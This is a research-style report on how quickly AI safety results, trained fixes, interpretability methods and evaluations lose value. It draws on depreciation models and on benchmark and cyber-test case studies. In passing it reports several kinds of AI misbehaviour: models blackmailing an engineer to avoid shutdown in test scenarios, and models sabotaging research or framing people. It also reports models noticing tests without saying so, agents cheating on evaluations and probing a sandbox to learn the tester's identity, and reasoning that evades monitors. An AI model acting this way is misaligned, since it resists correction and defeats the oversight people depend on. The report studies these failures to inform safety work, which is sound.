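The only extension, in November 2022, replaced most of the single guesses with probability distributions. The best constant spending rate came out at 4% to 6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. This version uses the same returns before and after an alarm, which should avoid the problem with units, but Cook warns that it used few samples.

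Cook and Corlouer expect the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research by people the funder does not pay. They suggest approximating this outside research by letting the research stock appreciate. A single rate would then combine the decay of old research with the arrival of new research from elsewhere, so it could be positive even if old research were decaying rapidly.

### The quality-adjusted research year

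The Center for AI Safety wanted to compare programmes that bring people into the field, such as student courses, prizes and conference events. In 2023 it published models that measure their benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a full year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less than this. A professor's year counts as ten, for example, and an engineer's as a tenth. The benefit per participant is

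scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

over a 60-year career, minus what the person would have done without the programme.

Under the time discount, research that begins a year from now is worth 20% less than research that begins today. An undergraduate halfway through a degree needs roughly eight years to finish a PhD. Over that time the discount factor compounds to 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so one research year now is worth about six research years then.

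The Center's 20% annual rate reduces the value of research more the later someone does it, so it favours work done now. Depreciation at the same rate would have the opposite effect. It reduces the value of research according to its age when people need it, which favours work done shortly before the critical period.

Suppose that the critical period comes at a known time T and a researcher does a year's work at time s. With depreciation, a share e^(−δ(T−s)) remains when it is needed, which is larger for later work. The Center's discount multiplies this by 0.8^s, or e^(−0.223s). The product is proportional to

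e^((δ − 0.223)s)

Later research is worth more than earlier research if δ is above 0.223, and less if it is below. At δ = 0.03, a year of research done eight years from now is worth 0.21 of a year done now. At δ = 0.25, Cook's guess for influence, it is worth 1.24, so applying that guess to research would more than cancel the Center's preference for early work.

Whether an analyst should multiply the two depends on what the 20% already includes. The Center defines it as the difference in value between a research year starting today and one starting next year, so the figure should already account for depreciation. But the Center justifies it only by the growth of the field. New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers work on neglected questions and can shape what follows. The Center thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models,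 might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier, and considers even 30% plausible. If the 20% does account for depreciation and research depreciates at 0.25, starting a year earlier would have to make research about 60% more valuable before depreciation. The interpretability example doesn't support an effect that large.

The Center adds that short timelines would justify a higher discount. This separate argument can hold even if research depreciates quickly. Suppose the critical period has a constant chance λ of arriving each year. Research planned for time s is useful only if the critical period has not arrived by then, which has probability e^(−λs). If it hasn't, the expected decay factor from that point is λ/(λ + δ), the same as for research done today. Depreciation then lowers the value of all research by the same factor, and only λ determines how much better it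 is to work now. A 20% discount corresponds to λ = 0.223, or a mean wait of four and a half years. Depreciation is a reason to postpone research only if people will be able to tell when the critical period is near.

### Students or professionals?

The choice of rate changes which programmes look best, because professionals can do research immediately and students mostly cannot. At 20%, a prize for finding trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI model) produces 390 quality-adjusted research years per million dollars, and research stipends for undergraduates produce 340. Without adjustments for the time discount, changes in productivity and the chance that people leave AI, the prize produces about 5,500 and the stipends produce 18,000.

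Other professional programmes keep a large lead at a 20% discount rate. A workshop at a major machine learning conference scores 3,300, and a social event there scores 29,000. But at very low discount rates, the undergraduate stipends become the best programme. The professional programmes stay in the same order at every rate because they all affect research at about the same time.

Participants' age also affects the scores of the student programmes. The three adjustments cut the score of the Atlas Fellowship, which is for high-school students, about 70-fold, compared with 20-fold for a university group that includes PhD students. The university group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

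If research a year from now is worth 20% more than research today, perhaps because the research needs more advanced models, then a research year eight years from now is worth 4.3 present ones instead of a sixth of one. The Center acknowledges that its own view is not a consensus. The value of a future PhD graduate's work differs by a factor of about 26 between these two assumptions, so people who disagree about the rate will disagree about student programmes even if they agree on everything else.

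The other inputs are weak too. Estimates of how many participants change their research topics combine the beliefs of people who run such programmes with the Center's judgement of each topic's relevance. Most of the social event's benefit comes from a tiny change in topic per person, multiplied over many participants who each cost little. Its score of 29,000 is therefore no reason to think that social events at conferences are 85 times as useful as stipends.

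### Persistence as a variable

In the 2023 Rethink Priorities report, Muñoz Morán measures the value of reducing extinction risk rather than the value of research. In earlier versions of the model, the unit of time was a century, and an action usually lowered risk for exactly one century. Muñoz Morán uses years instead and lets the effect last for P years, where P can be any number.

Let r_t be the risk of extinction in year t and v_t the value of that year if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is

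E = Σ (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)…(1 − r_t) × v_t

An action removes a fraction f of the risk in each of the next P years and then stops working entirely. Its value is E with the action minus E without it. In one example, the chance of extinction over the next century is 20%, or 0.22% a year, and the yearly risk afterwards is 0.01%. Halving the risk for the next five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now.

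For more realistic actions, the report uses f = 0.0001. Muñoz Morán calls this one basis point, but it is a ten-thousandth of the existing risk rather than a hundredth of a percentage point. Kept up for a century, it would lower a 20% risk by only about 0.18 basis points in the usual sense. With every future year worth the same, the results are as follows, in years of present-day value:

| Persistence | Constant risk | High risk now, low risk later |
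| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.00010 | 0.0018 |
| 5 years | 0.00050 | 0.0089 |
| 50 years | 0.0047 | 0.088 |
| 500 years | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 years | 0.044 | 0.31 |

Muñoz Morán writes that persistence can multiply the value of an action by up to 30 in the constant case. In the table, the value rises about 440-fold between durations of one year and 2,000 years, so the thirtyfold figure presumably refers to a narrower range of durations.

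The gains from longer persistence diminish because humanity may not be there to benefit. For constant risk r, the value of the action works out as

f × (1 − (1 − r)^P) ÷ r

Each additional year that the reduction persists adds f times the chance of surviving until then. A constant risk of 0.22% a year reproduces the table, and at that level even a permanent reduction is worth only about 450 times as much as a one-year reduction.

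At this level of risk, adding a year to an action that lasts a hundred years is worth only 20% less than adding a year to one that lasts one year, although Muñoz Morán describes the latter as much more valuable. Value is almost exactly proportional to persistence over the first 50 years, so an analyst can ignore the diminishing gains for the durations that matter in AI safety. The diminishing gains would matter sooner if the yearly risk were much higher.

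The formula can also be used to compare persistence with a depreciation rate. If the reduction fades at rate δ instead of stopping after P years, its value is approximately f/(δ + r). Cook's rate of 0.25 for influence is then equivalent to about 4 years of full effect, and the rate of 0.03 for research to about 32 years. Muñoz Morán gives the example of a law restricting computing power for AI that a new government would probably overturn after five years, which is close to the 4 years implied by Cook's guess for influence.

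### How long can a risk reduction last?

Muñoz Morán proposes that persistence is unlikely to exceed 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken an action's effects and someone else will probably do something similar eventually. Some actions may reduce risk a lot for a short time and others a little for a long time, but few reduce it a lot for a long time. Muñoz Morán calls this an empirical hypothesis and offers no data for it. Muñoz Morán also leaves open how to measure persistence when someone else would have taken the same action four years later.

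The write-up says that under the 50-year limit, an action could be worth anywhere between a ten-thousandth of a year and two billion years of present-day value. The upper figure seems to be another mistake, since the largest value in the full table for 50 years of persistence is 546,000. Either way, most of the range comes from assumptions about how much better the future will become. If risk is high now and low later, assuming that the value of the future grows with the cube of time rather than staying constant multiplies the result by about six million.

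That uncertainty matters a great deal when comparing extinction risk with other causes, but much less when choosing between two safety projects, because both protect the same future. Extending persistence from 5 to 50 years multiplies the value about tenfold whether or not the future grows. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* concludes that great value requires relatively high persistence, which could be implausible, and calls for better empirical estimates of how long different interventions last.

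Some readers objected to another assumption, that yearly risk never falls below a positive floor, even in the scenario where it declines exponentially. They argued that a civilisation which has survived several severe dangers might become extremely safe, with a yearly risk far below 0.01%. The floor guarantees a finite expected value for the future, and Muñoz Morán acknowledges that the proof fails if risk decays exponentially to zero.

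A lower floor would make extinction risk work more valuable overall, but it would not make long persistence more important. Suppose the risk after the dangerous century were 0.001% a year instead of 0.01%. The expected future after that century would be about ten times as long, so an action that works during the century would be worth about ten times as much, whether it lasted 5 years or 50. An action's effect after the century would gain nothing, because there would be a tenth as much risk to remove and ten times as much future to protect. Persistence beyond the dangerous period would therefore become relatively less important. (Rethink Priorities' separate cross-cause model takes a simpler approach to long persistence and gives risk reductions no effect after the year 3023.)

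## How fast research results and technical fixes lose value

No published study seems to have followed a large sample of AI safety results to see how many are still useful several years later. Economists have long studied a similar problem, the depreciation of company-funded research, so their estimates offer an outside check on guesses such as Cook's 3% a year.

### What business research suggests

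Companies rarely sell their research on an open market, so economists cannot observe its price or output. Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, instead infer the depreciation rate from how much companies choose to spend on research.

Their model assumes that a company keeps spending until an extra dollar of research brings in only a dollar of expected profit. Research starts to pay after two years, and its contribution then shrinks by a fraction δ each year. Meanwhile sales grow at a rate g, and the company discounts later profits at a rate r. Once the research starts to pay, each dollar of first-year profit stands for a stream of profits worth

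(1 + r) ÷ (r + δ − g + gδ)

With r at 8.9%, the value Li and Hall use, and g at an invented 5%, the stream is worth about $7.05 if research loses 11% of its value a year and about $2.99 if it loses 31%. Faster decay makes research less worthwhile, so companies do less of it. Li and Hall use this relationship to find the δ that best fits spending and sales in ten US industries between 1987 and 2007, and they estimate how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish at the same time. The table gives their yearly losses for three industries, converted into the continuous rates and half-lives used in earlier sections.

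| Industry | Value lost each year | Continuous rate δ | Half-life | Share left after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 30.8% | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 16% |
| Semiconductors | 22.6% | 0.26 | 2.7 years | 28% |
| Drugs | 11.2% | 0.12 | 5.8 years | 55% |

These figures are less precise than they look. Another table in the same paper gives 40.0%, 28.4% and 16.9% for the three industries under the same stated assumptions, and the paper does not explain the difference. For cars, the two tables give 73.3% and 27.7%, and the higher figure drops to 11.9% if carmakers expect a 1% return on their research instead of 8.9%. Older methods also disagree with each other. Two of them, applied to the same 16,750 US firms, put the yearly loss for drugs and medical instruments at 15% and −11%, and the negative figure would mean that old research gains value.

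Asking companies directly doesn't help much either. Two British surveys found that research stays useful for a median of six years, but when the same person answered twice for the same company, the answers differed by 3.9 years on average. Only the order of the three industries and the rough size of the rates, which are several times Cook's 3%, seem safe to use.

Li and Hall's rates also measure lost profit, which can result from competition as well as obsolescence, and only obsolescence makes safety work less useful. When a patent runs out and other manufacturers copy a drug, the inventor's profit collapses, but the drug works as well as before and probably reaches more patients. If a rival AI developer copies a safety technique, the original developer loses an advantage and the world becomes safer. Li and Hall deliberately exclude these benefits to others, known as spillovers. In an earlier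 version of the paper, they found that rates based on large companies' accounts were mostly higher than rates for whole industries, and suggested spillovers as a possible reason. Rates based on private profit therefore probably overstate how quickly knowledge goes out of date.

There is also a reason to think these depreciation rates are too low for AI safety. The rate for software fell between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, and Li and Hall attribute the fall to the stable environment that personal computers with Intel chips and Windows gave programmers. The rate for semiconductors fell after 2000, when progress in microprocessors slowed. AI safety researchers have had no stable platform, because the systems they study change every few months. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger, so estimates have to rely more on evidence from AI systems themselves.

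### Do fixes carry over to new situations?

Anthropic's safety training provides a clear example of depreciation. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down in fictional scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. That training was good enough when people mainly chatted with models, but not once models began to read email and take actions by themselves.

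To address this, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to use them. Training on these reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses in the training data also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

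Training on cases like the test produced good scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models.

Training on reasons worked across a wider range of situations. In another dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did best in the audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate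 was 19% instead of about 1%. In a different experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Transfer between situations is related to persistence over time, though distinct from it. Future models will meet situations that no present test contains, and a fix that works only on cases resembling the test is unlikely to work there. This favours training on reasons, and Anthropic has used these methods on every released model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale to more capable models, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when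 its training rewards cheating.

A later statement from the same company, Anthropic, is less encouraging. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026) reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments, which found that some methods generalise better than others, not that any method generalises everywhere. But it suggests that seven months of further work had not solved the problem, which is a reason not to assume that training on reasons will stay useful for long just because the early results were good.

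How well a fix works also depends on the rest of a model's training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A dataset that works well today could therefore become more or less useful when a developer changes an earlier stage of training.

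Model size alone may be less of an obstacle to reusing a fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used to develop them. But those larger models came from the same period, and a model from two years later will probably differ in more than size.

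Monitoring methods can lose value from one model to the next. Many developers watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only this text therefore catches less, although its code is the same. Lindsey treats this as a reason to invest in methods that inspect a model's internal activity, so those methods became more valuable as monitoring written reasoning became less effective.

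All this suggests separating a fix from the recipe for making it. A correction trained into one model goes out of service with that model, but the developer can apply the same recipe to the next one. If the recipe keeps a share s of its value from each generation to the next, and developers release n generations a year, then

δ = −n × ln(s)

With two generations a year, a recipe that keeps 80% of its value each generation has a δ of 0.45 and retains 41% of its value after two years. One that keeps 50% each generation has a δ of 1.4. These percentages are invented to illustrate how quickly small losses add up.

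### Sparse autoencoders, from rise to partial replacement

Neurons are the natural units for interpretability researchers to study, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. In one well-known case, the same neuron in an image model fired for cars seen from the front and for the faces of cats. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these concepts. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

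The method spread quickly from 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a summary of the field, reports that more than 34 million interpretable features were extracted from a single model, Claude 3 Sonnet. There were early doubts about how faithful the features were. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activity in just one layer of a language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

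In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after what Longterm Wiki describes as limited results in safety applications. By December, the team had changed direction more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards practical problems on which the team can measure progress.

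Other researchers kept the method or built on it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presented a new variant. A month earlier, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary language. One language model describes internal activity in words, another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and the two are trained together to improve the reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not say so.

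In October 2026, interest returned to the neurons that the field had given up on. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the design make 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the argument a working hypothesis.

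In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes each neuron in a language model fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools do. Neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

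Explaining models neuron by neuron may become less useful as models grow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that only a few neurons matter at any moment, which would make a model much easier to study. Their figures came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 others. To keep their predictions nearly unchanged, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If that trend continues, explaining a single prediction neuron by neuron will take more work in each larger model.

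Some of the work on sparse autoencoders is clearly out of date. A dictionary of features for Claude 3 Sonnet describes only that model, which Anthropic has replaced several times. The researchers' skills and methods have lasted better. Nanda and colleagues found that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers transferred well to other important problems. Autoencoders that use ordinary language still follow the same basic plan of compressing a model's activity into something readable and checking it by reconstructing the activity.

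The older research on neurons even gained value, which a constant rate of decay cannot represent. If Cammarata is right, superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 from the beginning, and a cost-effectiveness estimate should count part of the loss on sparse autoencoders under the chance of failure instead of depreciation. The same goes for many attempts at "unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so those fixes never had the value that a low test score implied.

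These dates don't give a reliable depreciation rate. If sparse autoencoders lost half their value in the roughly two years before DeepMind lowered their priority, δ would be about 0.35, close to Li and Hall's figure for software. But a team's priorities are a poor measure of a method's usefulness, and another leading team was still improving this one more than a year later. This is also a single case, and it is well known because the change of direction was so public.

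### Transfer to a different kind of AI

The evidence so far concerns large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and other data and then refine with examples and rewards. The first AI capable of causing a catastrophe might work differently. For example, it might gain most of its abilities by updating a memory while in use, or rely heavily on explicit symbolic reasoning. Research on language models could still help if it transfers to such a system, directly or indirectly.

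Direct transfer means applying a result to the new system. Methods that use only a system's behaviour, including many tests, need little change. Some interpretability methods might also carry over, since different systems that learn about the same world may represent it in similar ways. A general-purpose AI needs only a small part of its knowledge for any one task, so splitting its activity into a few active components could remain useful. Work on controlling an untrusted AI can apply even more broadly, since much of it requires only that the AI be a program running on a computer.

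Researchers can often reuse an experiment even when its findings no longer apply. Suppose researchers train a language model to pursue a hidden goal and then test whether auditors can discover it. Others could repeat the experiment on a new kind of AI, perhaps with AI systems doing most of the labour. They would need new results, but reusing the original question and design would save them time.

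One main objection is that some research depends on a peculiarity of current models. Studies of written reasoning, for example, would be nearly worthless for a system that writes none. A more fundamental objection is that a new kind of AI might generalise differently from its training, so a repeated experiment could run smoothly but give misleading results. A questionnaire that reliably identifies sycophantic language models might be useless for predicting the new system's behaviour. Faults that researchers plant in the new system might also resemble its naturally occurring faults less closely than they do in language models.

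Indirect transfer works through the language models themselves. Developers already use them to write code and run experiments, so language models will probably help to build, train and monitor whatever replaces them. Trustworthy models would make that work safer, whereas badly misaligned ones might sabotage it or pass their own goals on to the new system. Research on language models can therefore be valuable even if none of it applies to the new AI. It has to stay useful until language models have finished helping to build and supervise that AI, which could be long after they stop being the most capable systems.

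A weakness of this argument is that language models that follow instructions reliably also help people who want to build more capable AI quickly, and a faster transition leaves less time for safety work. Indirect transfer can therefore keep research useful for longer but make it less valuable in each year of use.

Many people discount research on current models because the dangerous ones will be far more capable. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research says he thinks this argument is "mostly right" but leaves out two ways in which models as capable as today's could still matter once dangerous models exist.

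Developers may be unable to make models much stronger than current ones while staying confident that the models aren't secretly working against them. The best trusted models would then resemble those of 2025, and developers would use them to monitor stronger models and as a clean baseline in experiments. Greenblatt predicts that trusted models will be a lot more capable than that, but finds it plausible that they won't be, especially if dangerous AI arrives soon.

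The other is the cost of computing, which may limit experiments more than labour does once AI systems do most safety research. That makes small models attractive. In Greenblatt's example, an experiment takes a million runs of a large model, and an AI researcher uses a thousand runs to set it up. Suppose the researcher puts in ten times as much effort and finds an equally informative version on a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power per run. The total falls from 1,001,000 to the equivalent of 20,000 runs of the large model, about a fiftieth as much. A large share of future safety research might therefore use models no more capable than those of 2025, and test beds designed for such models would stay useful.

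Both arguments imply that some work keeps its value, but not that the rest decays more slowly. If a share w of the value never expires and the rest decays at rate δ, the decay factor after a wait of T years is w + (1 − w)e^(−δT). With δ at 0.7 and a wait of five years, the factor is 0.03 if w is 0 and 0.22 if w is 0.2. The 0.2 is invented, and Greenblatt gives no figure, but the durable share again matters more than how fast the rest expires.

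### A range of rates by type of result

The rates below are judgements that fit the evidence above. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Type of result | Range for δ | Half-life | Share left after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction trained into one model | 1 to 3 | 3 to 8 months | Under 1% to 14% |
| Recipe against a specific fault | 0.45 to 1.4 | 6 to 18 months | 6% to 41% |
| Interpretability or monitoring method | 0.25 to 0.7 | 1 to 2.8 years | 25% to 61% |
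| Finding about how training generalises | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.7 to 7 years | 45% to 82% |
| General concept, proof or experimental design | 0.02 to 0.1 | 7 to 35 years | 82% to 96% |

The range for corrections assumes that most users move to a newer model within about a year. The range for recipes comes from the calculation with two generations a year. A recipe that teaches reasons belongs nearer the lower end of that range than one that trains on the test. For interpretability and monitoring methods, the lower end is close to Li and Hall's rate for semiconductors, and the upper end allows for the faster pace of AI. The range for findings about generalisation, such as the advantage of teaching reasons, runs from roughly the rate for drugs to roughly the rate for software. The last row, for general concepts, has the least evidence because those in AI safety are too new for anyone to have seen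 them last 20 years.

Cook's guess of 0.03 for all research falls only in the last row. It is defensible for a field whose value is almost entirely in general ideas, but too low for one that mostly repairs current models. Suppose half of a portfolio's value is in recipes that decay at 0.8 a year and half is in concepts that decay at 0.05. After five years, 40% of the value is left, equivalent to a constant rate of 0.18, which is near the top of Cook's published interval. Over two years the equivalent rate is 0.30, because the recipes lose most of their value early.

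The ranges also depend on AI continuing to change at about the pace of 2025 and 2026. If developers released four generations a year instead of two, and each differed from the last as much as generations do now, the range for recipes would double to between 0.9 and 2.8. Concepts and proofs would lose value faster only if the new generations also made the old questions irrelevant.

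## How fast evaluations lose value

Evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, lose value differently from technical fixes. A fix goes out of date when models change in ways its inventors didn't plan for, whereas a test of ability usually does so because models improve until they pass it. The test's designers know this will happen eventually, but not how long it will take.

A report on a particular model loses most of its value when the developer replaces that model, which happens after about six months if there are two generations a year. The test itself can stay useful for longer, because testers can run it on the next model for as long as it remains informative.

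### Why a test stops being informative

The simplest reason an evaluation loses value is that scores approach the maximum. If every leading model answers about 95% of the questions correctly, the remaining differences are mostly chance. But high scores can also mean that the questions have leaked into training data. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, warns that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. The score alone doesn't show whether a model has the ability being tested or has already seen the questions. Leaked questions do more harm than high scores that reflect real ability, because people may credit a model with an ability it lacks outside the test.

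Models can also recognise a test or cheat on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Three months earlier, it described an agent that had worked out the institute's name from inside an isolated test environment. Cheating on a capability test makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead developers to take unnecessary precautions. Recognising a test of behaviour is more dangerous, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

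Finally, the system can change after testing. At present a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed between updates, so a result holds until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, and after six months the safety report no longer matches the model. Continuous testing might not help, because the assistant could learn from the tests too. According to the essay, frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale, so this is a possible future loss.

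### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test on which people compare models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and those scores are close to its apparent ceiling. Their index takes the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, and divides it by the standard error (SE), which measures how large a gap chance alone would typically produce:

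R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

S = e^(−R²)

S is near 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is small compared with the standard error, and near 0 when the gap is large. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 91% on a test of 400 questions. The study's formula gives a standard error of 8.0 percentage points, so R, the gap divided by the standard error, is 0.50 and S is 0.78.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. "Nearly half" is only a rough figure, because the index measures just how closely the top scores cluster and can also be high when the best models are all stuck at the same low score. The results also depend on an assumption about how test size affects chance variation. When Akhtar and colleagues changed it, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only about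 a fifth of them stayed in the same band, out of five.

Among benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. The difference was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the study considered all the properties together. These shares can't be converted directly into a lifetime. If the younger group is one year old on average and benchmarks saturate at a constant rate, 42.9% implies a rate of 0.56 a year, and 94% should be saturated after five years, not 54.5%. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the study included only benchmarks still in use, so many that saturated early and fell out of use are missing. Newer benchmarks may also saturate faster because AI is progressing faster.

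The other consistent predictor was size, and larger tests were less saturated. This is partly due to how the index is calculated. If the test in the example had 10,000 questions instead of 400, the same scores would give an index of 0.29. Larger tests do measure small differences better, but if the added questions are of the same difficulty, models will be able to answer them all just as soon.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The study's examples of durable benchmarks include the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Neither did keeping the questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

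### Fourteen months for a mathematics test

A mostly secret test can still lose its value quickly, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. The research group Epoch AI launched it on 11 July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. The best score was then about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by 12 September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the test saturated 14 months after its launch.

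If tests expired at random with a mean lifetime of 14 months, their depreciation rate would be 0.86 a year, well above the range suggested earlier for interpretability methods. Tier 4 was useful for an even shorter time, because a test provides little information when nearly every model fails it, and at launch all the models together had solved only three problems.

Leaks probably don't explain the rise in FrontierMath scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and could see 28 of its 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20, the opposite of what a leak would produce. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison covers only one of the models that contributed to the rise.

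Errors in the test are a bigger complication. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had been unanswerable as first written, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original version. Some of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% may therefore come from fixes to the test. The final score is unaffected, so the test's end date is more reliable than the rise in scores leading up to it.

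### A cyber test solved on first use

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into unaided. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

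Zero Energy immediately lost its value as a test of whether the best models could break into such a network, but it is still somewhat useful for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI has found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so the range could remain informative about open-weight models for several more months. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a corrected version might stay useful a little longer.

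The speed of progress gives a rough way to predict how long a new test will last. AISI measures the length of cyber task, in hours of a human expert's time, that models complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of how quickly this length doubles fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a test needs tasks h times as long as models can now manage and the length doubles every D months, then

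lifetime = D × log₂(h)

If h is 8, a value chosen only for illustration, the test lasts 24 months at the older estimate and 14 at the newer one. If it takes five months to build, testers can use it for 19 months at the older estimate or 9 at the newer one. At the newer rate, a test with h = 2 would expire before it was finished. AISI says that recent models have exceeded its earlier trends, so even these lifetimes may be too long.

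These two cases are well known partly because the tests lost value so quickly, and others have lasted longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a cyber test with several levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges at the level labelled hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any at the highest level. Including tasks that no current model can do seems to be the most dependable way to extend a test's life, although it means paying for questions before they are informative.

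### What outlasts the questions

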